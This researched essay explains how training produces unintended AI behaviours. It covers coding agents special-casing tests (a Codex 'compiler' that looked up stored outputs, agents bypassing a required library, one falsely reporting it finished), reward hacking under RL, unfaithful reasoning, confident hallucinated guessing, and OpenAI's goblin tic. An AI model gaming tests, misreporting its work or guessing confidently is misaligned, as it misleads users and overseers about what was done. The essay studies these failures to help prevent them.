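Outsiders cannot repeat Claude's training, but they can measure how often a finished agent passes the tests it sees without doing what the user asked. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each checking a single feature, as often as they liked. Held-out tests then checked the features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The written specification also requires the combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so *SpecBench* treats the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking.

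Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Held-out scores were often much lower, and with Claude Code the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy. Gaps were larger for weaker models and larger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size was only a rough predictor.

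The clearest special-casing came from OpenAI's Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected candidates by their scores on the visible tests, so it picked the table.

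Here the score and the rejected alternative are both known, so there is little doubt that the visible tests selected for stored answers. But the selection was among programs during a single task, and the model did not change. Zhao and colleagues trained no models, so their results cannot show how the agents acquired the habit of storing answers.

Deliberate exploits like this one were rare, and most of the gap came from other faults. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its author had written separate code for each feature and the parts could not share information. The visible tests did not favour this design, since a program whose parts shared information would also have passed them all. The tests did favour the compiler's stored answers, which scored 44 points higher than the honest attempt. A gap between visible and held-out scores therefore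 does not measure the rate of special-casing or show that the visible tests selected for anything.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combined features. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks a signal to do it, and can widen the gap when the work is too difficult. The compiler result is consistent with the idea that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent is asked for more than it can honestly deliver.

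Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, found another way a high score can mislead. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library (code that other programs can call). A set of 222 tests checked how the table behaved in a demonstration program. The agent could not read the tests, but in 12 of the 18 runs it could execute them and see which failed.

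In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 scored 221 or 222, and the other, in which the agent never ran the tests, scored 161. However, in seven of these 12 runs, at least one of the four main parts of the library was missing or unused because the agent had written that behaviour directly into the demonstration program. One agent reported that it had finished the library, although its project didn't contain one.

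Ma and colleagues checked these findings by disabling parts of the libraries and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed because the demonstration program contained its own copy of the code. In a Claude run where the demonstration program used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. This is the causal test from the first section, and it shows that a high score did not require a working library. Bypassing the library brought no advantage either, since four of the six Claude runs with access to the tests scored 222 while using the library throughout.

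The Microsoft team does not call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library passes all of them. The code was also general, so it was not special-casing, but it was in the wrong place. The team leaves open whether reinforcement learning on test results taught the agents to work this way.

Held-out tests can also misclassify individual programs. Gabor and colleagues reviewed suspicious cases by hand and found three programs by Claude Code that relied on a shortcut and still passed both the visible and the held-out tests. They also found honest programs that failed a held-out test because they were too slow or didn't handle an unusual input.

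### What happens when training pays for shortcuts

Training experiments give more direct evidence about the cause. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which cheating in 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples was enough to set off widespread cheating during later reinforcement learning.

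The 1% matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Getting models to learn the exploits was harder than the researchers expected, and Qwen models learned them very slowly unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) examined its own training data, which were software problems from GitHub with a reward for passing the tests. An automated review found that 30% of one model's attempts overfitted to the visible tests, a category close to special-casing. Of these attempts, 51.6% succeeded, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. This implies that about 64% of the attempts that did not overfit succeeded.

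A lower overall pass rate for overfitted attempts doesn't mean that the reward discouraged overfitting, because models tend to overfit when a task is hard. Consider a hypothetical set of 200 attempts, half at easy tasks and half at hard ones. All 100 attempts at the easy tasks are honest, and 80 pass. At the hard tasks, 40 attempts are honest and 4 of those pass, while 60 overfit and 30 of those pass. Overall, 50% of the overfitted attempts pass, compared with 60% of the honest ones. Yet on the hard tasks, overfitting raises the pass rate from 10% to 50%. Since GRPO compares attempts at the same task, it would reinforce overfitting here. Readers can't tell from the published averages whether that happened in the Qwen Team's data.

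The evidence is stronger for another shortcut, retrieving an existing solution, for example from the internet. The model did this in 4.3% of the attempts, and 72.3% of those succeeded. The Qwen Team then compared reinforcement learning on test results alone with a version that also penalised suspicious behaviour. A monitor checked each attempt's commands and network accesses for signs such as a search for the original fix. On average across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

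The fall does not prove that the tests had selected for the shortcuts, because a penalty can suppress a by-product too. The run without the monitor is more informative because, as training went on, the model passed the tests more often and a growing share of the passes relied on flagged shortcuts, as one would expect if the shortcuts were earning the reward. However, the monitor mainly looked for copied solutions, so the result is weaker evidence about special-casing. The monitor also supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so any shortcut it missed would have counted as clean.

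### Training on honest programs only

In 2025, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues studied whether special-casing could become more common even when training never rewarded it. They used simple programming problems with a few tests each, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so only a special-cased program can pass all the tests.

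The team first gave the problems to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, or it would get no reward. A second language model classed 28% of the answers as special-cased. The team sampled ten answers to each problem and kept one that did not special-case, dropping the problem if all ten did. After further checks, they had 146 answers, each containing some reasoning and an honest program.

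They then used these answers for supervised fine-tuning in two ways. In the standard version, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In the other, they removed the instruction to special-case, so the same answers followed an ordinary request for a program. They tested the resulting models on new problems of the same kind.

Standard training made GPT-4o-mini special-case tests less often. Training without the instruction made it special-case more often than before, although none of the 146 training programs contained special-casing. Training other models on the same answers without the instruction raised special-casing in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, special-casing was more common after this training than after standard training.

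The rise in special-casing in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o is a by-product relative to both signals in the procedure, because the filter removed special-cased programs and the imitation loss rewarded the models for reproducing honest ones. The rise was not strictly unintended, since the team was trying to produce a model that hacks. But a developer who filtered out every special-cased program to prevent the behaviour could have ended up with the same dataset.

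Azarbal and colleagues think the cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. Across the 146 answers, the model mentioned the tests in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In the answer about the smallest of three numbers, it pointed out the faulty test and considered adding a condition to work around it, but then wrote a correct program. In another trace, it proposed returning the first of three numbers in some cases to satisfy the tests, but the program it then wrote correctly returned the largest. The filter checked only the programs, but fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the reasoning as well.

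The prompt matters because training changes a model most where the text is unexpected. Suppose the model assigns a remark about passing the tests a probability of 50% when the prompt demands it and 5% after an ordinary request. The loss on that remark is about 0.7 with the instruction and 3.0 without it. Removing the instruction therefore trains the model more strongly to make such remarks habitually.

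This could also explain why training on the same answers had opposite effects on different models. Suppose a model reasons about passing the tests in 10% of its answers and special-cases in half of those, for an overall rate of 5%. Training then raises the share with such reasoning to 32%, the share in the training data, and lowers the chance of special-casing after it to 30%, because every training example ended honestly. The overall rate rises to 9.6%. If the model had started with such reasoning in 90% of its answers, the same training would have cut its overall rate from 45% to 9.6%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini may have started with a high share of such reasoning, but nobody has measured these quantities in them.

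### Other explanations for the rise

The judge used to filter out special-cased programs missed two or three, which the team removed after searching for suspicious words and reading many of the answers. Others may have slipped through, but the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice form of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Both versions of the training also used the same 146 answers, so missed cases alone would not explain why special-casing rose in one version and fell in the other. A hidden special case might still do more harm when no instruction accounts for it.

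Another objection is that filtering may have removed the problems where special-casing came most naturally. The remaining answers might then be the most hack-like ones possible on problems that do not lend themselves to hacking. Sampling ten answers to each problem reduces this concern. Even if a model special-cased 90% of the time on some problem, there would be a 65% chance of getting at least one answer without special-casing, so most such problems would stay in the dataset.

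Critics have a better case against one of the comparisons by Azarbal and colleagues, who report that training on honest programs without the instruction to special-case produced nearly as much special-casing as standard training on special-cased programs only. The prompts in that standard training included the instruction, so the model could learn to special-case only when asked. In a fairer comparison, with the instruction removed from both sets, special-cased programs had the larger effect, so the content of the programs still mattered. The main finding does not depend on either comparison because it concerns the rise from the model's own starting point.

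The most serious gap is that the team did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning. If special-casing rose in that case too, the reasoning could not be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's outputs even when the outputs seem unrelated to those traits. This works best when the two models share the same origin. GPT-4o-mini trained on its own answers and showed the strongest effect, so subliminal learning may have contributed there. It is unlikely to explain everything, because removing the instruction also led to more special-casing than standard training did in the other models.

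About half of the traces never mentioned tests, and when the team examined ten at random, seven looked innocent. This weakens the explanation somewhat, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Anthropic demonstrated this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet prompts containing grading code that revealed an answer. When the model switched to that answer, it essentially never said in its reasoning that the code was why.

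The reasoning is still the most likely cause, because the data contains suspicious passages and the effect appears in several models. Rewriting those passages while keeping the programs would test this directly. Until someone does that, the experiment is stronger evidence that special-casing can arise as a by-product than of how it arises.

### Where better labels help

A better label is a test or a judge that marks special-cased programs as failures. If the two compilers in SpecBench had been compared on held-out tests, the genuine one would have won by 43% to 0%. In the example with eight attempts at a hard task, hidden tests would give the special-cased program a reward of 0, the same as the seven honest failures. Every weight would then be zero, and training would no longer reinforce special-casing. It would not discourage special-casing either until some honest attempts succeeded, so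 a model that had already learned the habit might keep it for a while.

Better labels would not have prevented the rise in special-casing in Azarbal's experiment, because all 146 programs already had the correct label. A stricter judge would have approved the same answers, and the models would have learned the same reasoning. The team would have had to change the reasoning or the prompt instead. The search that chose the stored compiler outputs selected for special-casing, while the fine-tuning on honest programs produced it as a by-product.

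According to Anthropic, special-casing earned the reward in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's case, as it did in the compiler's. Azarbal and colleagues agree that rewarded hacking is a likely explanation for such behaviour in leading models, and say their own mechanism is almost certainly not the cause there. But the two mechanisms can occur together. Reinforcement learning that rewards a special-cased program also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, and some of that reasoning may remain after the developer corrects the tests.

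## Confident guessing: one cause in pretraining, another in grading

Hallucination, in which a model states a plausible falsehood as fact, can begin during pretraining, whereas both explanations for special-casing concerned later training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

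The team, three of whose four members worked at OpenAI, argues that pretraining makes such errors likely and that the usual way of grading models then keeps them common. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for the journal *Nature* and adds experiments.

### Why fitting text produces false dates

Suppose a training text gives the birthday of someone the model has never read about. The model's best option is to spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. If it put 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and shared the remaining 1% evenly among the dates, the loss would be about 10.5. Texts that mention a person's birthday usually give the date, so pretraining teaches the model to produce one.

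A user who then asks for the birthday gets one of 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. If the training text contains no errors, putting probability on a false date never lowers the loss, and moving that probability to the true date would lower it. The false dates are therefore a by-product relative to the pretraining loss, which selected only for completing such sentences with a date.

Kalai and colleagues show that models would make errors even if their training text contained none. But real training text contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Repeating a falsehood from that text lowers a model's loss, so pretraining selects for errors of that kind.

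### From writing statements to judging them

To make the argument general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They prove that

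error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the frequency of those statements in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two differed, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss.

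An unknown birthday has one true date and 364 false ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. That is correct for the false dates and wrong for the true one. Because the true date makes up half of the test, the classification error rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, on the share of the model's dates that are wrong. The actual share is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

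The factor of two comes from the two ways of misjudging a statement. A false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than twice that share, over 1/|E|, of what the model writes. A true statement below the threshold has too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are false when errors far outnumber truths.

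The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fits its training text badly, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This bound uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions will be of people who do not appear in the data at all. The model has to guess those birthdays and will nearly always be wrong. The bound holds even if the model remembers every fact it saw once, because those facts are used only to estimate how much it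 has never seen.

The 20% is approximate because the full bound subtracts terms that shrink as the training data grow. For birthdays and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

Other hallucinations need a different explanation. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model reads the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count, so the error didn't come from a missing fact. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Invented references are also hard to attribute to facts seen only once, because most publications are mentioned in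 several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### When a guess pays

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests don't reward that answer. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

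If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). For guessing to raise the expected score only above a chosen confidence t, L/(1 + L) must equal t, so L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. With a penalty of 3, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points at 70%. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

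The causal test from the first section gives a slightly awkward result for grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" leaves the score for that question at 0, so the falsehood earned nothing. But a model that guesses on 100 questions, with a 10% chance of being right each time, scores about 10 points and gives about 90 false answers. This reward selects for guessing, and the falsehoods come with it. They resemble spandrels more than asterisks, because a model that can't tell which guesses are right can't drop the wrong ones without losing points.

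False answers can also earn points directly if the grader makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that many benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long, incorrect answers.

OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, which is fairly clear evidence that the company does not intend confident guessing. When the reward favours guessing, training therefore selects for a behaviour the developer did not intend, as it does with special-casing.

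### What accuracy rewards in practice

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations should get 5 or 6.

The team then compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says that a model should ideally give as many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible, but developers often report only accuracy. The last column below subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

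| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

On ordinary questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than the newer model, although it is wrong almost four times as often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published with the preprint, reported a similar gap from an earlier evaluation. The newer model answered 26% of questions wrongly and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%.

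When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. Only about one in eleven of the additional guesses was right, but that was enough to raise its accuracy above o4-mini's.

The two finished models may differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which part of their training made one of them abstain. In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues had models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models changed in the same directions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that reduced hallucination in all four models.

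The team proposes stating the scoring rule in each question, so that it is clear when a model should guess. With the rule stated, the method improved scores at every nonzero penalty. Scores also improved at zero penalty, but there the researchers used a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

### From benchmarks to rewards

The argument is weakest where it moves from benchmarks to training. A public benchmark score does not change a model unless a developer trains the model on the same scoring rule. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Vempala calls the 2025 work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* version says that developers' choices of data, architectures and algorithms effectively optimise benchmark scores. That is plausible, but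 Kalai and colleagues did not examine the rewards that any laboratory uses.

One way benchmarks could still matter is if a laboratory used the same rule as its reward. Developers often use it for mathematics, as in the experiments on answer length. It is not publicly known whether they grade questions about birthdays the same way, and a habit of guessing learned on mathematics might not carry over to such questions.

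Alternatively, a laboratory might train several versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark scores. This would favour guessing even if training had never rewarded it. It would be selection among models, like the search that kept the stored compiler outputs, and changing the reward might not stop it. This pressure seems to have limits, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

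*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a model may invent an answer either because it cannot retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for not abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. A high error rate on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a reward caused the guessing.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

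*TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards under GRPO. Both gave −1 to a wrong answer, but one also gave −1 to an abstention, while the other gave 0. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the first reward, but the second preserved a meaningful amount of it. This shows that a reward can select for guessing when it scores errors and abstentions the same.

The weights in GRPO explain the result. Suppose eight attempts at a question include one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. If right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, the weights are +0.875 for the right answer and −0.125 for each of the others, as with the eight programs in the last section. Training discourages abstention as strongly as error, and only specific answers ever get a positive weight. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the weights are +1.25 for the right answer, +0.25 for each abstention and −0.75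 for each wrong answer.

The second reward can make a model abstain too much. If a model answers a question wrongly four times and abstains four times, each abstention gets a weight of +0.5 and each wrong answer −0.5, even if a ninth attempt might have been right. *KARL* (2026) found that groups with no right answers dominated what the model learned about abstaining. The model abstained more and more early in training, and once all its attempts at a question were abstentions, every weight was zero and learning stopped. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, accuracy improved but the model stopped abstaining.

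*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and presents it as a "dynamical caveat" to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. They calculate the best response under a scoring rule, but training may get stuck before the model reaches it. Too much abstention also deprives users of correct answers. In *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, the model sometimes said "I don't know" to questions that it answered correctly in most of its other attempts.

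The reward for abstaining also sets the confidence threshold for answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable r for "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) is greater than r, which means p is greater than (1 + r)/2. The threshold is 50% with r = 0 and 75% with r = 0.5. By choosing r, a developer decides how many questions the model should leave unanswered to avoid errors, and the right choice is different for a medical assistant than for a quiz assistant.

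Developers can avoid fixing the threshold during training by rewarding accurate statements of confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model give a confidence c with each answer and sets the reward at v − (c − v)², where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula comes from averaging the abstention rule over all thresholds. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.09 when it reports 30% confidence and −0.27 when it reports 90%. The developer can hide any answer whose stated confidence falls below whatever threshold suits the product.

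Putting the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, has had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models this way did not make them behave differently at different thresholds, and offers a new method to correct this. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more when the prompt stated a higher threshold. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

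### Which stage to repair

Whether a hallucination is a by-product depends on the stage of training. When a base model states a false birthday, the error is a by-product of learning to fit text. If reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward later makes the model offer a date more often, that reward has selected for guessing. The same false date can have both causes, because the reward strengthens a habit the model learned in pretraining.

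If a base model's training text never contained a person's birthday, the model needs another source for it, such as a web search, or later training that teaches it to abstain. A better scoring rule cannot supply the missing fact, and removing errors from the text would not be enough either, since the bound already assumes there are none. When a reward has encouraged guessing, the developer has to change the reward. Search leaves the model unsure about fewer questions, but a right-or-wrong reward still favours guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

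*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this second remedy. It argues that a language model must always produce a next token and has no mechanism for withholding an answer, so incentives can change only the style of what it writes. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The objection is weaker still because GPT-5-mini could evidently tell, to some extent, which questions to decline. When it chose to answer, 43% of its answers were right, compared with about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess.

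## Goblins in ChatGPT: rewarded under one personality, spread to the rest

In late 2025, people noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers about other things. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples from users, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". Like confident guessing, the habit had causes in more than one stage of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward for one optional conversational style, and describes how it spread to answers where nobody had asked for that style.

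### How the investigation reached the Nerdy personality

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time. It has not published the absolute rates, so these percentages don't show how common the words were.

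Mentions rose much more with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and this time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities, which are settings that change the chatbot's manner through a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

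This concentration alone doesn't show that training rewarded goblins. Almost any model will use whimsical metaphors when prompted to be playful, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. But neither explains why mentions kept rising from one model to the next. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, citing OpenAI's chart, mentions under the Nerdy personality were 3,881% higher with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2. OpenAI suspected that the increase came from training its models to follow personality instructions.

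### What the reward audit compared

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

A reward with no preference would favour the words in about half of the datasets by chance. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more out of 21 would favour the words only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI picked out the most striking reward, so the probability of getting such a result by luck could be higher than 1.3%. But that reward belonged to the personality with by far the most goblins, which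 would be quite a coincidence if the preference were only luck. The post reports how often the reward favoured the words, but not by how much.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks both prompt goblins and earn high scores. It doesn't show that the goblins themselves raised the scores, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A causal test would change only the goblin and keep the rest of the output the same.

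Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Four are plain and score 0.4. The other four are playful and score 0.8, and two of these mention a goblin. The goblin answers average 0.8 and the remaining six average 0.53, so the audit would show a preference for goblins. But replacing each goblin with an equally playful phrase would leave the scores at 0.8, so the goblins would be a by-product relative to the Nerdy reward, like the asterisks in the ten-program example.

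OpenAI's post explains the creature metaphors in two ways. Near the beginning, it says that the company "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which would mean that training selected for them. Its later summary says that playful style was rewarded and that some of the rewarded examples contained the tic, which would make the tic a by-product.

The size of the increase supports the first version. If the reward depended only on playfulness, and goblins appeared only in playful answers, training would multiply both by the same factor. Because the prompt called for playful language, presumably at least a quarter of the answers were already playful, so training could have multiplied them by four at most. The fortyfold rise in goblins suggests that the reward favoured something narrower than playfulness, or that another stage of training added to the rise. Training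 on the Nerdy reward therefore probably selected for creature metaphors, but OpenAI has not reported testing this by replacing the creatures and scoring the answers again.

The evidence about intent is clearer. OpenAI wanted a playful style, but the parts of the Nerdy prompt that it published don't mention creatures, and it removed the reward once it found the preference for them. It concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, so it objected mainly to the frequency. Mother Jones writes that human evaluators had ranked the playful answers highly, but OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether people or a model produced the scores. Even if people enjoyed the goblins, that wouldn't show that OpenAI wanted them everywhere, just as raters' preference for long answers doesn't show what a developer wants.

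### How the habit reached other personalities

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, so the audit could not explain why goblins appeared in other answers. It therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 5% with the prompt, a share of 0.02% without it would have risen to about 0.1%.

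A model uses the same weights under every prompt, so an update that makes it more likely to mention goblins under one prompt can also do so under another. The Nerdy reward was never applied to ordinary answers, so mentioning goblins in them could not have increased it. If the reward did cause the spread, as OpenAI believes, the goblins in ordinary answers are a by-product relative to the Nerdy reward, even though training probably selected for the word "goblin" under the Nerdy prompt.

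A parallel rise could also have a common cause, such as another part of training that favoured creature words under every prompt. The audit makes this less likely because no other reward stood out. OpenAI could find out by repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, but it doesn't report having done so.

Goblin mentions changed much less evenly across personalities in ChatGPT than in training. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 737% under the Quirky personality, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the habit had spread in proportion, mentions under the default would have risen fortyfold too. The post does not explain the difference. The order of the personalities suggests that the habit spread most easily to styles that resemble Nerdy, although Quirky and Friendly may also have had their own rewards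 that favoured whimsy.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models. They instructed a model to mention goblins while answering thousands of ordinary requests, and kept the answers that did. They then fine-tuned the small models to imitate these answers under various system prompts that had no reference to goblins. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under other prompts, a gap of 17 percentage points. After training under the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap was 62 points, so the habit stayed mostly confined to the training prompt.

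Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes that persona, while training under an unusual prompt has a more local effect. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state before any fine-tuning. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, the further a prompt moved the activations, the less the behaviour trained under it tended to spread. The average correlation was 0.72 in the Qwen model and 0.59 in a Llama model.

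On this evidence, training under the Nerdy prompt alone should have spread goblins very little, though earlier training can change that. When Zhao and colleagues taught models to mention goblins under three prompts other than the default, the average rate outside the training prompt was 0.4%. When they taught the habit under the default prompt first and then under those three prompts, the rate reached 68%. The first round alone had brought it to 46%, so the second round added about 22 points, whereas without the first it added almost none.

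These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may spread habits differently. In a separate test, the team used GRPO to train a model on programming problems whose grader had a loophole, always under a prompt describing an expert programmer. After training, the model exploited the loophole in 50% of its answers under that prompt, 42% with no system prompt, and 54% under a prompt that told it not to. So a reward applied under one prompt can change behaviour under others. It is less certain that this would happen with a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy if goblins did not also appear in other training data.

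### From the model's outputs into its training data

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes these words more common in the model's outputs, developers reuse some of those outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the model becomes even more likely to use the words. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were justified.

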